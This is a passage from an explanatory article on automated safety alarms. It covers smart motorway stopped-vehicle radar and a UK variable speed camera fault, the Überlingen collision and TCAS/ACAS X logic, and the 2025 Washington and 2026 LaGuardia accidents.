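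ORR's table shows one target missed by a wide margin, although ORR takes comfort in all the misses being close. Between junctions 32 and 35a of the M1, alerts took 47.5 seconds on average, more than twice the permitted time. The radar detected 13 stops there, and ten of the alerts (77 percent) came within 20 seconds. If those ten took 10 seconds each, the other three took nearly three minutes on average. Judging the system by a national average hides such cases.

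After the roadworks ended, recorded stops in traffic lanes rose above their earlier level, even though drivers now had more emergency areas. National Highways suggests that better detection may be part of the reason. If so, better detection has made the road look more dangerous. ORR does not expect firm conclusions about the safety measures until 2028 at the earliest.

### How many of the alarms are real

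The alarm formula in the first section uses a false-alarm rate to calculate the share of alerts that are real. ORR publishes the share of alerts that are false, so the formula isn't needed here. If 5 percent are false, 95 percent are real, compared with 9 percent for the detector in that section's example.

To achieve this, the radar must very rarely raise an alarm for a moving vehicle. Suppose, for illustration, that a million vehicles passed through the tested schemes and 926 of them stopped. The radar detected 786. For 95 percent of its alarms to be real, it could raise only about 41 false ones, or one for every 24,000 vehicles that kept moving. At the 1 percent false-alarm rate of the earlier example, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only 7 percent of all alarms would be real. The radar has an easier task than an air traffic conflict alert, because it detects vehicles that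 have already stopped, while the alert must predict where two aircraft will be in two minutes.

The published 5 percent has a weakness, however. For many alerts, the recorded footage did not show enough for the reviewers to decide whether a vehicle had stopped, and the calculation leaves these out. Adding up the results for 19 of the 25 schemes gives the following:

| Alerts in 24 hours, 19 schemes | Number | Share |
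|---|---|---|
| Matched a stop on camera | 977 | 31% |
| False | 60 | 2% |
| Unverified | 2,092 | 67% |
| Total | 3,129 | 100% |

The share of alerts that were real lies between 31 percent, if every unverified alert was false, and 98 percent, if every one was real. It is probably nearer the top of that range, since 94 percent of the alerts that reviewers could check were real. But the unverified alerts may differ from the rest, for instance because they come from places where the camera's view is poor.

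Repeated alerts also make the radar look more accurate. The 977 correct alerts came from only 509 stops, and the operator gets one alarm for each place. If each stop is counted once and the 60 false alerts are assumed to be separate, 89 percent of the checked alarms were real. That still meets the requirement and is probably closer to what an operator experiences.

### When the control room loses its equipment

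On 2 April 2025 a failure cut off National Highways' roadside cameras across the country, except in the Dartford and Hindhead tunnels, and later its emergency telephones. It lasted three and a half hours. The company lowered speeds and sent out patrols. If radar alarms still arrived, operators had no camera images to check them against. An operator can reasonably close a lane without checking when about nine alarms in ten are real, but with the detector in the first section, about ten in every eleven such closures would be unnecessary.

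A failure of DYNAC is worse, because the alarms reach operators through it. The radar could detect a stopped car without anyone in the control room finding out. In July 2025 National Highways did a month of planned maintenance on the software, and ORR records one interruption that affected drivers, from 23:00 to 05:30. The company lowered speeds and warned drivers through signs and social media. It can choose a quiet night for planned work and set the signs beforehand, but it can't do this when the software fails without warning.

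The power supply is another shared weakness. On 28 June 2025 a power failure on the M25 disabled the radar, MIDAS, signs and cameras along 1.3 kilometres of road for more than 33 hours. This was a common-cause failure, because the equipment that detects a stopped car, the camera that confirms it and the sign that warns other drivers all lost power at the same time.

ORR counted 280 outages on all lane running motorways in 2025. Of these, 207 were power cuts and 73 were system outages, down from 120 the year before. Electricity companies must give notice of planned cuts only where the supply has a meter, so National Highways has been installing meters. The share of power cuts recorded as planned rose from 29 to 44 percent.

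Ordinary faults add to these outages. In December 2025 the radar was available 98.5 percent of the time nationally. The equipment that drivers see was available less often, at 94.2 percent for the signals that show speed limits and the red X and 89.1 percent for text-only signs.

The enforcement cameras had the best availability that month, 99.5 percent. In the same month, National Highways announced that some of them had been producing wrongful speeding cases for years. Availability measures whether equipment is online and free of known faults, so a camera can count as fully available while using the wrong speed limit. In its assessment, ORR left the fault to a separate government review.

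### Cameras that enforced an old limit

National Highways announced on 15 December 2025, in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly*, that it had found about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of more than 6 million. An activation occurs each time a camera records a vehicle as speeding, and not all activations lead to a penalty.

The fault dates from a camera upgrade that began in 2019 and affected 154 cameras of a type called HADECS3X. When a sign changed, the camera went on using the old limit for about ten seconds, according to The Independent's *Speed camera error could see thousands of convictions scrapped*. In this example, the sign changes from 40 to 60 mph at 12:00:00 and back to 40 at 12:30:00, and every car is travelling at 55:

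| Time | Limit on the sign | Limit in the camera | Result at 55 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:59:55 | 40 | 40 | correct activation |
| 12:00:05 | 60 | 40 | wrong activation |
| 12:00:15 | 60 | 60 | correctly ignored |
| 12:30:05 | 40 | 60 | no activation, though the car is over the limit |

The result in the last row can be deliberate, because drivers need a few seconds to slow down. The law firm Irwin Mitchell, in *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, traces the fault to a ten-second grace period that should prevent activations just after a limit changes. A simple delay provides that grace when the limit falls, but penalises drivers who obey the new sign when the limit rises. A camera that enforced the highest limit shown in the past ten seconds would be fair in both cases.

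Reports from November 2026 give a different figure for the programmed delay, 17.33 seconds. Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra* explains that if a limit changed and then changed back within that time, the camera kept the old value throughout. If a sign went from 40 to 60 and returned to 40 after 12 seconds, a driver who had lawfully sped up could pass the camera before having time to slow down, and the camera would have no record that 60 was ever allowed. A minister's statement to Parliament describes two groups of victims: drivers who had too little time to react, and drivers whom the cameras recorded after the limit had already changed. The published accounts do not explain why the two delay figures differ.

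### How the fault came to light

A second organisation, the police, examined the cameras' evidence and decided whether to prosecute, but it relied on the data that National Highways supplied. A record that gave a limit of 40 mph and a speed of 55 mph looked like any other speeding case, so nothing in it alerted the police to the error.

Dashcam footage from a driver on the M5 gave independent evidence of a mismatch between the sign and the camera. Avon and Somerset Constabulary alerted National Highways on 25 January 2025, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026). Tracey Westall's review, which the article summarises, concluded that the fault might have stayed hidden without the footage.

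National Highways did not tell the Department for Transport until 10 September, when it reported a problem on the M5 and said it was checking for it elsewhere. On 13 October it told ministers that the fault was national. Four days later it instructed its supplier to stop sending variable-speed data to the police. *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a written statement by the minister Simon Lightwood, gives these dates. If wrong activations continued at an average of about one and a half a day, about 400 more occurred between the police alert and the halt.

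The public did not learn of the fault for another two months. Lightwood said the government had waited until it had an approved solution, because an earlier announcement might have weakened confidence in enforcement and changed how people drove. That is a serious reason, since drivers who know that cameras are off may speed. But the delay also meant that people the police had wrongly penalised went on believing they had broken the law.

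### Why the totals hid it and time stamps would not

From January 2021 to mid-October 2025, 2,650 of 6 million activations were wrong, or about 0.04 percent. On average, that is about one and a half wrong activations a day among 3,400. Each of the 154 cameras produced one roughly every 100 days, and each of the 22 police forces involved received one about every two weeks.

Nobody could have found the wrong activations by watching totals. Even if speeding drivers arrived at random, the daily count would typically vary by about 60, the square root of 3,400. Weather, holidays and roadworks make the real variation larger. Counting for longer hardly helps, because the random variation also grows. Over the whole period it would be about 2,400, close to the 2,650 wrong activations. An analyst would also have to know how many activations there should have been, and nobody knew that.

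Complaints were also an unreliable way to detect the error. Many drivers dispute speeding tickets, and few can prove what a sign displayed at a particular second. When the camera instead kept a higher limit after the sign had changed to a lower one, drivers who escaped a penalty had no reason to complain.

Comparing records would have worked much better. Each activation has a time and a limit that the camera applied, and the sign system can record when each limit appeared. A program can compare the camera's limit with the sign's at the time of each activation and list every mismatch. In the example above, it would show 60 on the sign and 40 in the camera at 12:00:05. One mismatch is enough to start an investigation, however many other activations were correct.

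Even a cruder search, covering every activation in the ten seconds after a sign changed, would have left far fewer to check. If a sign changes 20 times a day, those periods add up to 200 seconds, or 0.23 percent of the day. Assuming activations are spread evenly, about 14,000 of the 6 million would fall in those periods. They would include the 2,650 wrong ones, so nearly one in five would be wrong, compared with one in 2,300 overall.

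The comparison needs accurate clocks. If the camera's clock runs eight seconds behind the sign's, the check will miss most of a ten-second delay or report errors that never happened. The sign record must also come from the sign itself, because if it came from the message that sets the camera's limit, one late message could corrupt both records. Similarly, the conflict monitor in a traffic-light cabinet takes its readings from the lamp wires.

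National Highways must have had usable records, because it later counted wrong activations back to 2021. To prevent wrongful prosecutions, it added a "data check" that the cameras had lacked when they went into service. The company did not describe how the check works, but the name suggests a comparison of this sort.

### Refunds, and the argument over how serious it was

The government promised to refund fines, remove penalty points and correct any wrongful prosecutions. According to The Independent's *How motorists can claim money back if wrongly caught speeding*, most of the affected drivers had taken speed awareness courses, which the police offer as an alternative to a fine. The newspaper put the number of wrongful prosecutions in the low double digits and said very few people had lost their licences. Lord Burnett, a former lord chief justice, pointed out that penalty points also raise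 insurance premiums, by amounts that drivers find hard to prove.

The response went far beyond the 2,650. Police chiefs told all affected forces to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault was involved. This ended tens of thousands of courses and thousands of penalties and prosecutions, most of them presumably involving people who had been speeding.

National Highways stressed that the error was rare, with fewer than two activations a day on a tenth of its network. The Department for Transport told The Independent that safety "was never compromised" (*Speed camera error sees thousands of drivers fined incorrectly since 2021*). Ministers added that the cameras cover only 0.2 percent of England's roads.

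The low rate does support the claim that a randomly chosen activation was very probably correct. The figure for road length supports much less. Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, responds that smart motorways depend on drivers obeying the limits and the red X. He also suspects that the fault affected every HADECS3X camera, whereas Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* puts the number at 154 out of 400. The mileage gives Ames's suspicion some support, since the minister Justin Madders put the affected network at 440 miles, almost exactly the length of all England's smart motorways.

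The wrong activations probably endangered nobody, but the loss of enforcement might put people at risk. National Highways announced in December 2025 that it was introducing the fix. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reports that it was still not in place by 13 October 2026, and that ministers could not say when it would be. National Highways had sent out extra patrols, and the police could still use mobile cameras and other fixed cameras.

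The government published Westall's review on 17 November 2026. It identified ten missed opportunities to deal with the fault sooner. The causes it listed included limited use of data, wrong assumptions about the scale of the problem, warnings that went unheard and a limited understanding of the technology at a strategic level. Westall is a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, which oversees National Highways, so the review was not fully independent of the government. Its findings were still critical, and both the department and National Highways accepted its recommendations.

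On the same day, Madders announced that joint testing by National Highways and the Home Office had found another possible fault from the 2019 upgrade. National Highways estimated from modelling that the circumstances that could trigger it had a probability of at most 0.1 percent, and nobody had found a real case. The Home Office still revoked the cameras' type approval, a status that makes it easier for courts to accept their data as evidence. The Home Office had concluded that nobody could resolve the problems to its satisfaction in a reasonable time, according to Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026). National Highways is also ending its enforcement contract with Verra Mobility, which supplied the cameras.

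The signs still display variable limits, and National Highways is using patrols, existing CCTV and number-plate cameras to monitor compliance and help identify offenders. The speed cameras could also enforce the red X, so losing them affects the protection of stopped vehicles as well as the enforcement of speed limits. In 2025 National Highways began combining its sign records with traffic detector data to measure how well drivers obey speed limits and the red X. That work could show whether drivers behave differently without the cameras.

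## A controller and an automatic system give opposite orders: Überlingen, 2002

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is the on-board safety net that tells airline pilots to climb or descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS units collided above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, and all 71 people on board died. One crew followed its TCAS instruction to descend. The other crew's TCAS instructed them to climb, but a controller had just told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller.

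The aircraft were a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Germany had delegated this part of its airspace to Switzerland, so a control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, draws on the flight recorders, radio and radar recordings, and data stored in the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

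### The night shift in Zurich

A redrawing of the Zurich control centre's sectors was planned for that night. Soon after 21:10 UTC, technicians switched the controllers' screens to a fallback mode. The screens stopped matching radar tracks to flight plans automatically, and the required separation rose from 5 to 7 nautical miles. The controllers also lost the visual conflict alert, which normally appears two minutes before two aircraft come within 6.5 miles of each other. An audible alert still worked, but it sounded only once aircraft were that close.

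At 21:23 the technicians disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A backup line remained for outgoing calls, but it developed a fault. This was a common-cause failure, because one maintenance job had removed both the warning on the controller's screen and the lines on which a neighbouring centre could warn him.

Both controllers on duty said they knew nothing of the written instructions for the maintenance work. A memorandum announced the fallback mode but did not state that the visual alert would be missing. At about 21:15 one of the two went to rest in a lounge, a habit that managers had tolerated for years when night traffic was light. The other then had to guide a delayed Airbus, which neither had expected, towards Friedrichshafen. Handling it required another radio frequency and a second screen, so he rolled his chair between the two positions. He also tried seven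 times to reach Friedrichshafen on the faulty telephone line. Two extra staff were in the room because of the maintenance, but nobody had told him their tasks.

At 21:33:24, a conflict alert went off in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre. Controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, and heard first a busy signal and later a ringing tone. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the controller they could not reach. Judging by the distances in the Tupolev's TCAS data, Zurich's missing visual alert would have appeared at about 21:33:00, giving the controller two and a half minutes' warning.

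### The last fifty seconds

Both aircraft were flying level at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed almost at right angles.

| Time | Miles apart | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | The controller begins to tell the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing; the Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down |
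| 21:35:00 | 6.3 | Zurich's audible alert sounds, and nobody in the room hears it |
| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | 1.6 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
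| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller had both aircraft on his screen at the same altitude for almost five minutes before he acted. He also had paper strips with their flight plans, but neither strip marked the point where the routes crossed. When he began his instruction, the gap was shrinking by a mile every five seconds, so the aircraft would be less than 7 miles apart in about seven seconds, and the instruction took nearly eight seconds to say. He could not see TCAS advisories on a display, so he could learn of them only from the pilots.

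The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display since about 21:33 and trying to work out where it was. They heard the controller's order to descend seven seconds before the TCAS advisory to climb. According to the BFU timeline of the cockpit recordings, the copilot, who had no official function on this flight, pointed out that TCAS "says 'climb'", and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. At 21:35:02 the pilot flying pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped steepening. The controller repeated his order a second later, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller then told the crew that the traffic was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, but the Boeing was ahead and to the left. This may have made the crew wonder whether there was a third aircraft.

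The Boeing's pilots could hear the controller's orders to the Tupolev, but the first order referred only to "crossing traffic". The copilot was out of his seat when the first advisory came. The captain switched off the autopilot and began to descend within about two seconds of that advisory. Neither pilot spoke to the controller until 23 seconds after the advisory. The TCAS units exchanged altitudes and intended directions but received no information about what the controller had said.

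The aircraft collided because the two crews followed orders from different sources. Either source alone would probably have kept them apart. EUROCONTROL found in simulations that the first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. If the Boeing's crew had instead ignored their advisory and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them.

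### How TCAS II chose its advisories

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal that triggers the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates the distance to each from the delay before the reply, the direction from a directional antenna, and the height from the altitude in the reply. According to a booklet on the system from the FAA, the alerts depend mainly on the time to closest approach, which engineers call tau:

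tau in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots.

At Überlingen the two aircraft were closing at about 730 knots. At 21:34:42 they were 9.94 nautical miles apart, so tau, the distance divided by the closing speed, was 49 seconds. At their altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, a warning to look for another aircraft, when tau reaches 48 seconds. At 21:34:56 tau was 35 seconds, the threshold for a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilots to change or hold their vertical speed.

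In a second test, TCAS divides the height difference by the vertical closing speed. This calculation is useless for two aircraft flying level at the same altitude, so TCAS then uses a fixed height limit, which is 700 feet for a resolution advisory at 36,000 feet. It also uses a minimum distance when aircraft are closing slowly, because one could otherwise drift very close to another while the calculated time to closest approach stayed long.

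To choose a direction, the program projects both flight paths to the point of closest approach. It compares climbing with descending, assuming that its own aircraft's pilot starts to respond within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. It usually chooses the direction that gives more vertical distance, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough distance without doing so. It then picks the mildest instruction that gives enough distance.

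When both aircraft have TCAS II, the first unit to choose whether its aircraft should climb or descend sends that choice to the other unit, which must choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction simultaneously, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. This coordination is the main reason for giving TCAS priority over a controller once it has issued an advisory, since a pilot who does the opposite of the advisory moves in the same vertical direction as the other aircraft. TCAS data are also more recent than the controller's. Zurich's radar picture updated every 12 seconds, and the collision came 36 seconds after the first resolution advisory.

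TCAS depends on the other aircraft's transponder reporting an accurate altitude, and warnings about terrain and sudden wind changes take precedence over it. A rule that crews must always obey TCAS would therefore be wrong. But if each crew decides for itself, both can make reasonable decisions that together leave the aircraft on course to collide.

### The rules before and after

The rules in force in 2002 gave crews contradictory guidance. ICAO described TCAS as an aid to pilots and preserved their "best judgement and full authority", but one of its annexes required them to avoid manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. The European aviation authorities advised pilots in a leaflet to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it. The Tupolev's flight manual treated visual lookout and obedience to air traffic control as the most important tools, and called TCAS an additional instrument.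 FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the ambiguity in ICAO's rules had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

BFU listed the crew's decision and the controller's late reaction among the immediate causes of the accident. It listed the inconsistent rules and Zurich's night staffing as systemic causes. Pilots now train to obey resolution advisories immediately, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator. The European Union adopted common operating procedures for airborne collision avoidance in a 2011 regulation, which is listed in the references of the article *TCAS II version 7.1*.

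The TCAS software was changed too. The version in both aircraft could reverse an advisory, but it worked poorly when two aircraft close in height were both descending, or both climbing, because one crew was disobeying its advisory. Version 7.1 detects this "vertical chase" and reverses the advisories, so that the obedient crew moves away from the other aircraft. Engineers had developed a reversal change before the accident, and EUROCONTROL's simulation showed that with it TCAS would have issued a reversal at Überlingen. The aircraft would then have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had responded. The new standard was not approved until June 2008, almost six years after the collision and seven years after a similar near miss in Japan.

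Version 7.1 also replaced the confusing instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Pilots were supposed to respond to the old instruction by climbing or descending more slowly, but some climbed or descended faster.

### Should controllers see the advisories?

TCAS can send its advisories to the ground. A radar station can request them through the transponder, and since version 7.0 the equipment has also broadcast each advisory when it first appears and every eight seconds afterwards. At the time of the accident, nobody had activated this link for controllers. It could help because ICAO's rules told controllers not to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, and a pilot who is busy avoiding a collision may report it late. The Boeing crew's report came too late to prevent the second order to the Tupolev, even if the controller had heard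 it.

Such a display might not have saved the aircraft, though. The controller gave the first order before there were any advisories to show. The second came seven seconds after the advisories, so they might not yet have appeared on a radar picture that refreshed every 12 seconds. A ground receiver for the broadcasts would be faster, but the controller would still have had to look at the right screen.

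Showing advisories to controllers also raises a problem of responsibility. Under ICAO's rules, a controller stops being responsible for separation when an aircraft leaves its clearance to comply with an advisory. At Überlingen, the screen would have shown "climb" beside an aircraft that was descending. A controller who assumed that the crew would soon obey might stay silent while the two aircraft got closer, and one who intervened might contradict the advisory just as the crew began to follow it. A useful display would probably have to show the aircraft's actual movement beside the advisory, and controllers would need rules for what to do when the two differ.

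### ACAS X and the price of an alarm

The FAA has developed a successor called ACAS X. TCAS II relies on thresholds and rules that engineers wrote by hand, whereas ACAS X selects advisories from a table of scores that a computer calculates in advance. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, explain that this table comes from a Markov decision process. This is a model in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the action taken. In a standard form, the calculation is

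*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)

*V*(*s*) = the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) among the available actions.

*s* is the current state of the encounter, such as the aircraft's relative height and speeds, and *a* is an action, such as "climb" or no advisory. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward, which is negative for anything undesirable. *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the next state will be *s′*, and Σ sums over every possible next state. *V*(*s′*) is the value of that next state if the system chooses its best action from then on, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total expected score of taking action *a* now.

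In this simplified example, an aircraft is flying level while another climbs towards its altitude. The other pilot will probably level off, but may not. The system can issue "climb" now or wait ten seconds and decide again. A near mid-air collision scores −10,000 and an advisory scores −10. The calculation starts with the later decision and works backwards:

| Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Later, if the other aircraft is still climbing: "climb", with a 2% risk of near collision | −10 − 200 = −210 |
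| Later, if the other aircraft is still climbing: no advisory, with a 50% risk | −5,000 |
| Now: "climb", with a 0.1% risk | −10 − 10 = −20 |
| Now: wait, with a 5% chance that the other aircraft keeps climbing | 0.05 × −210 = −10.5 |

Waiting has the better score because there is a 95% chance that no advisory will be necessary. If the chance that the other aircraft keeps climbing were 20%, waiting would score −42 and the system should issue "climb" at once. The two choices score equally when that chance is about 9.5%. If the designers raise the penalty for an advisory from 10 to 50, this threshold rises to 24%, so the system gives fewer unnecessary alarms but accepts more risk.

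In flight, ACAS X estimates the state, interpolates between neighbouring entries in the table and picks the action with the best score. It also applies some additional rules. It has 16 possible advisories, from "do not climb at more than 2,000 feet a minute" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500".

### Missed collisions and unnecessary advisories

Engineers compare these systems by their risk ratio, the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it in the same set of encounters. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference to the number of near mid-air collisions, and 0 means it prevents all of them.

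The FAA estimates that there are less than ten percent as many near mid-air collisions with TCAS as without it, a risk ratio below 0.1. These include some that TCAS itself causes. For example, if 100 encounters would end in a near collision without TCAS, and TCAS resolves 93 of them but causes one in an otherwise harmless encounter, eight remain and the ratio is 0.08. The FAA notes that adequate separation depends on pilots responding as the program expects, so a ratio calculated on that basis is of little use for assessing encounters like Überlingen.

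The risk ratio also does not measure unnecessary advisories. The FAA and the airlines rejected the collision warning systems of the late 1960s and early 1970s because the alarms would have sounded too often near busy airports, and pilots would have stopped trusting them. Later studies of radar data predicted that 90 percent of TCAS advisories would require an aircraft to move less than 300 feet vertically. When TCAS went into wide use, many aircraft moved much further and disrupted controllers' work.

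In the first airline trial of TCAS, Piedmont Airlines flew about 900 hours with the display hidden from the pilots. Shadow running of this kind shows developers when advisories would appear, but not how far pilots will climb in response. Version 7.0 later included changes to reduce both the number of advisories and the height that pilots gained or lost in following them.

### What the proofs cover

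Simulations can test millions of encounters and still miss a dangerous one. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case that meets stated assumptions. Cleaveland and colleagues say a direct proof for ACAS X is infeasible because its table has about 29 million regions, which produce at least half a trillion cases. Researchers have therefore defined a safe region for each advisory and proved the narrower result that a pilot who starts inside it and follows the advisory in any permitted way will avoid a near mid-air collision.

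*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the first of these theorems. If the encounter starts in a safe region and the system issues only advisories that meet the safety condition, no collision occurs, however often the cycle of advisory and movement repeats. The theorem depends on assumptions, for example about the pilot's reaction time. It does not establish whether a particular entry in the table meets the condition, so someone still has to compare the entries with the safe regions. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) presents a method for automatically deriving an explicit description of the safe region.

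The early proofs applied only if the other aircraft flew in a straight line, which would exclude the Tupolev's descent. Cleaveland and colleagues removed this restriction by modelling the encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved that, under certain conditions, one pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, even if the other makes the worst possible moves. One condition is that the other aircraft cannot change its vertical speed too sharply, since no strategy is certain to escape a more agile aircraft. The proof also does not cover a crew that disregards its own advisory.

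### Too low for an advisory: Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter. The collision happened at 8:48 in the evening, about half a mile southeast of the airport (NTSB, 2026). All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

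The jet had TCAS II, and its crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory followed. Wagner explains that the system worked as designed. To limit nuisance alerts, it suppresses resolution advisories when an aircraft is descending below 900 feet above the ground or climbing below 1,100 feet. Pilots are instructed not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone, so the crew had to spot a helicopter in the dark in the time that remained.

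The investigators simulated what newer equipment would have done. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gave the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, but it currently has the same height limits. When they lowered its limit to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 percent. With a trial version of ACAS Xr, a system still under development for helicopters, the risk fell by more than 50 percent without any change to the jet's equipment. These results apply to the circumstances of this accident, not to ACAS X in general. Wagner's presentation gives no estimate of how many extra alerts a 300-foot limit would cause on ordinary approaches, even though nuisance alerts were the reason for the higher limit.

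Other changes would make traffic advisories more useful. The jet broadcast its satellite-derived position but lacked ADS-B In, which receives such broadcasts from other aircraft. The FAA does not require ADS-B In, and FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* puts it at the top of the board's list. Displays that use it can show which way another aircraft is heading, which most TCAS displays cannot. The investigators also proposed spoken warnings that give the other aircraft's direction, distance and height, instead of just "traffic, traffic".

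AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists the limitations of both aircraft's collision-avoidance systems among the contributing factors, along with a blocked radio transmission and the helicopter flying too high. The main causes were flawed airspace design and failures in safety management. Lowering the altitude limit for advisories would still not provide warnings of collisions on the runway, because TCAS ignores aircraft it classifies as on the ground. Airports need separate surveillance equipment for that.

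## A runway warning that did not sound: LaGuardia, 2026

Thirty-five large American airports use ASDE-X (Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X) to guard against collisions on the ground. It shows controllers the aircraft and vehicles on runways and taxiways, and sounds an alarm in the tower when it predicts that two will collide. On the night of 22 March 2026, the alarm did not sound at LaGuardia Airport in New York as a landing jet and a fire truck converged on the same crossing.

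The jet was an Air Canada Express CRJ900 from Montreal with 76 people on board. A controller cleared it to land on runway 4, then cleared the truck to cross that runway when the jet was about 130 feet above the ground. The collision killed both pilots and sent 39 other people to hospital. Most of what is known comes from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), published on 23 April, which gives no cause. The investigation was still open in mid-October, according to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*. Wilder (2026), in *ASDE-X Failed To Alert in LaGuardia Runway Collision*, expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the accident.

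### How ASDE-X builds its picture

ASDE-X combines several kinds of sensor. Radar detects large objects on the airfield but does not identify them. Receivers around the airport also pick up transponder signals and compare their arrival times. Radio waves travel 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so the difference between two arrival times shows how much closer the transponder is to one receiver than to the other. Several such differences fix its position. Some aircraft and vehicles also broadcast their own satellite-derived positions, and the computers that track arriving flights supply further data.

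The software combines all this into tracks, each a record of one object's position and movement over time, with a call sign if a transponder supplies one. The alarm projects these tracks forward, as the conflict alert does for aircraft in flight.

The system has worked when it could track traffic reliably. At New York's Kennedy airport in 2023, an American Airlines 777 crossed a runway without clearance while a Delta 737 was accelerating along it. The NTSB found that the ASDE-X alarm sounded and the controller cancelled the Delta take-off five seconds later.

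### Seven vehicles, two targets

The fire truck, call sign Truck 1, was leading seven vehicles to a United Airlines jet whose crew had reported an odour in the cabin after two aborted take-offs. None of the seven had a transponder, so ASDE-X could track them only by radar. While they waited close together on taxiway D, their radar reflections repeatedly merged and separated. The display showed two targets instead of seven, and the software could not form a track reliable enough to compare with the jet's.

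The software requires a reliable track because radar errors can make a parked vehicle appear to move. Suppose two trucks stand 10 metres apart, and the radar shows them first as one target and a second later as two. If the software matches the old target to the wrong new one, a parked truck appears to have jumped several metres in a second, perhaps towards the runway. An alarm that responded to such movements would sound whenever vehicles queued. Ignoring them avoids those false alarms, but the software can then miss a vehicle that really does leave the queue.

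AviationPros' *Port Authority Fire Truck in Fatal LaGuardia Airport Crash* reports that a replay of the ASDE-X data showed no vehicle crossing the runway at the time of the collision. This missed detection was also a silent error, because a display with two targets waiting on a taxiway looks ordinary. Technicians had done the weekly maintenance the day before. AVweb's *NTSB: LaGuardia Surface Alert System Did Not Trigger* reports that the vehicles behind Truck 1 did not begin to cross. The preliminary report does not explain why no track formed once Truck 1 had pulled away from them.

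### Red lights at the crossing

LaGuardia also has runway entrance lights, red lamps set in the taxiway between the line where traffic must hold and the runway. ASDE-X switches them on when an aircraft is about to land or take off. The lights depend only on the aircraft's track, so the confusion among the trucks did not affect them.

| Time | Seconds before collision | Event | Jet's distance from crossing | Truck 1 |
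|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:36:51 | 33 | Entrance lights come on | 1.2 nautical miles | stopped, 460 feet from the runway |
| 23:37:04 | 20 | Controller clears the truck to cross | 4,400 feet | stopped |
| 23:37:07 | 17 | Crew repeats the clearance and sets off | 3,700 feet | starting to move |
| 23:37:11 | 13 | Jet passes the start of the runway | about 2,800 feet* | 410 feet away, 12 mph |
| 23:37:15 | 9 | Controller first tells the truck to stop | about 1,900 feet* | about 300 feet away, 20 mph* |
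| 23:37:17 | 7 | Jet's main wheels touch down | 1,450 feet | past the holding line, 24 mph |
| 23:37:20 | 4 | Controller repeats the order | about 800 feet* | just over 100 feet away, 29 mph |
| 23:37:21 | 3 | Entrance lights go out | about 600 feet* | about 60 feet away* |
| 23:37:22 | 2 | Truck enters the runway | 400 feet | 30 mph |

*Estimated from neighbouring entries. The time of the first order comes from the jet's cockpit recorder.

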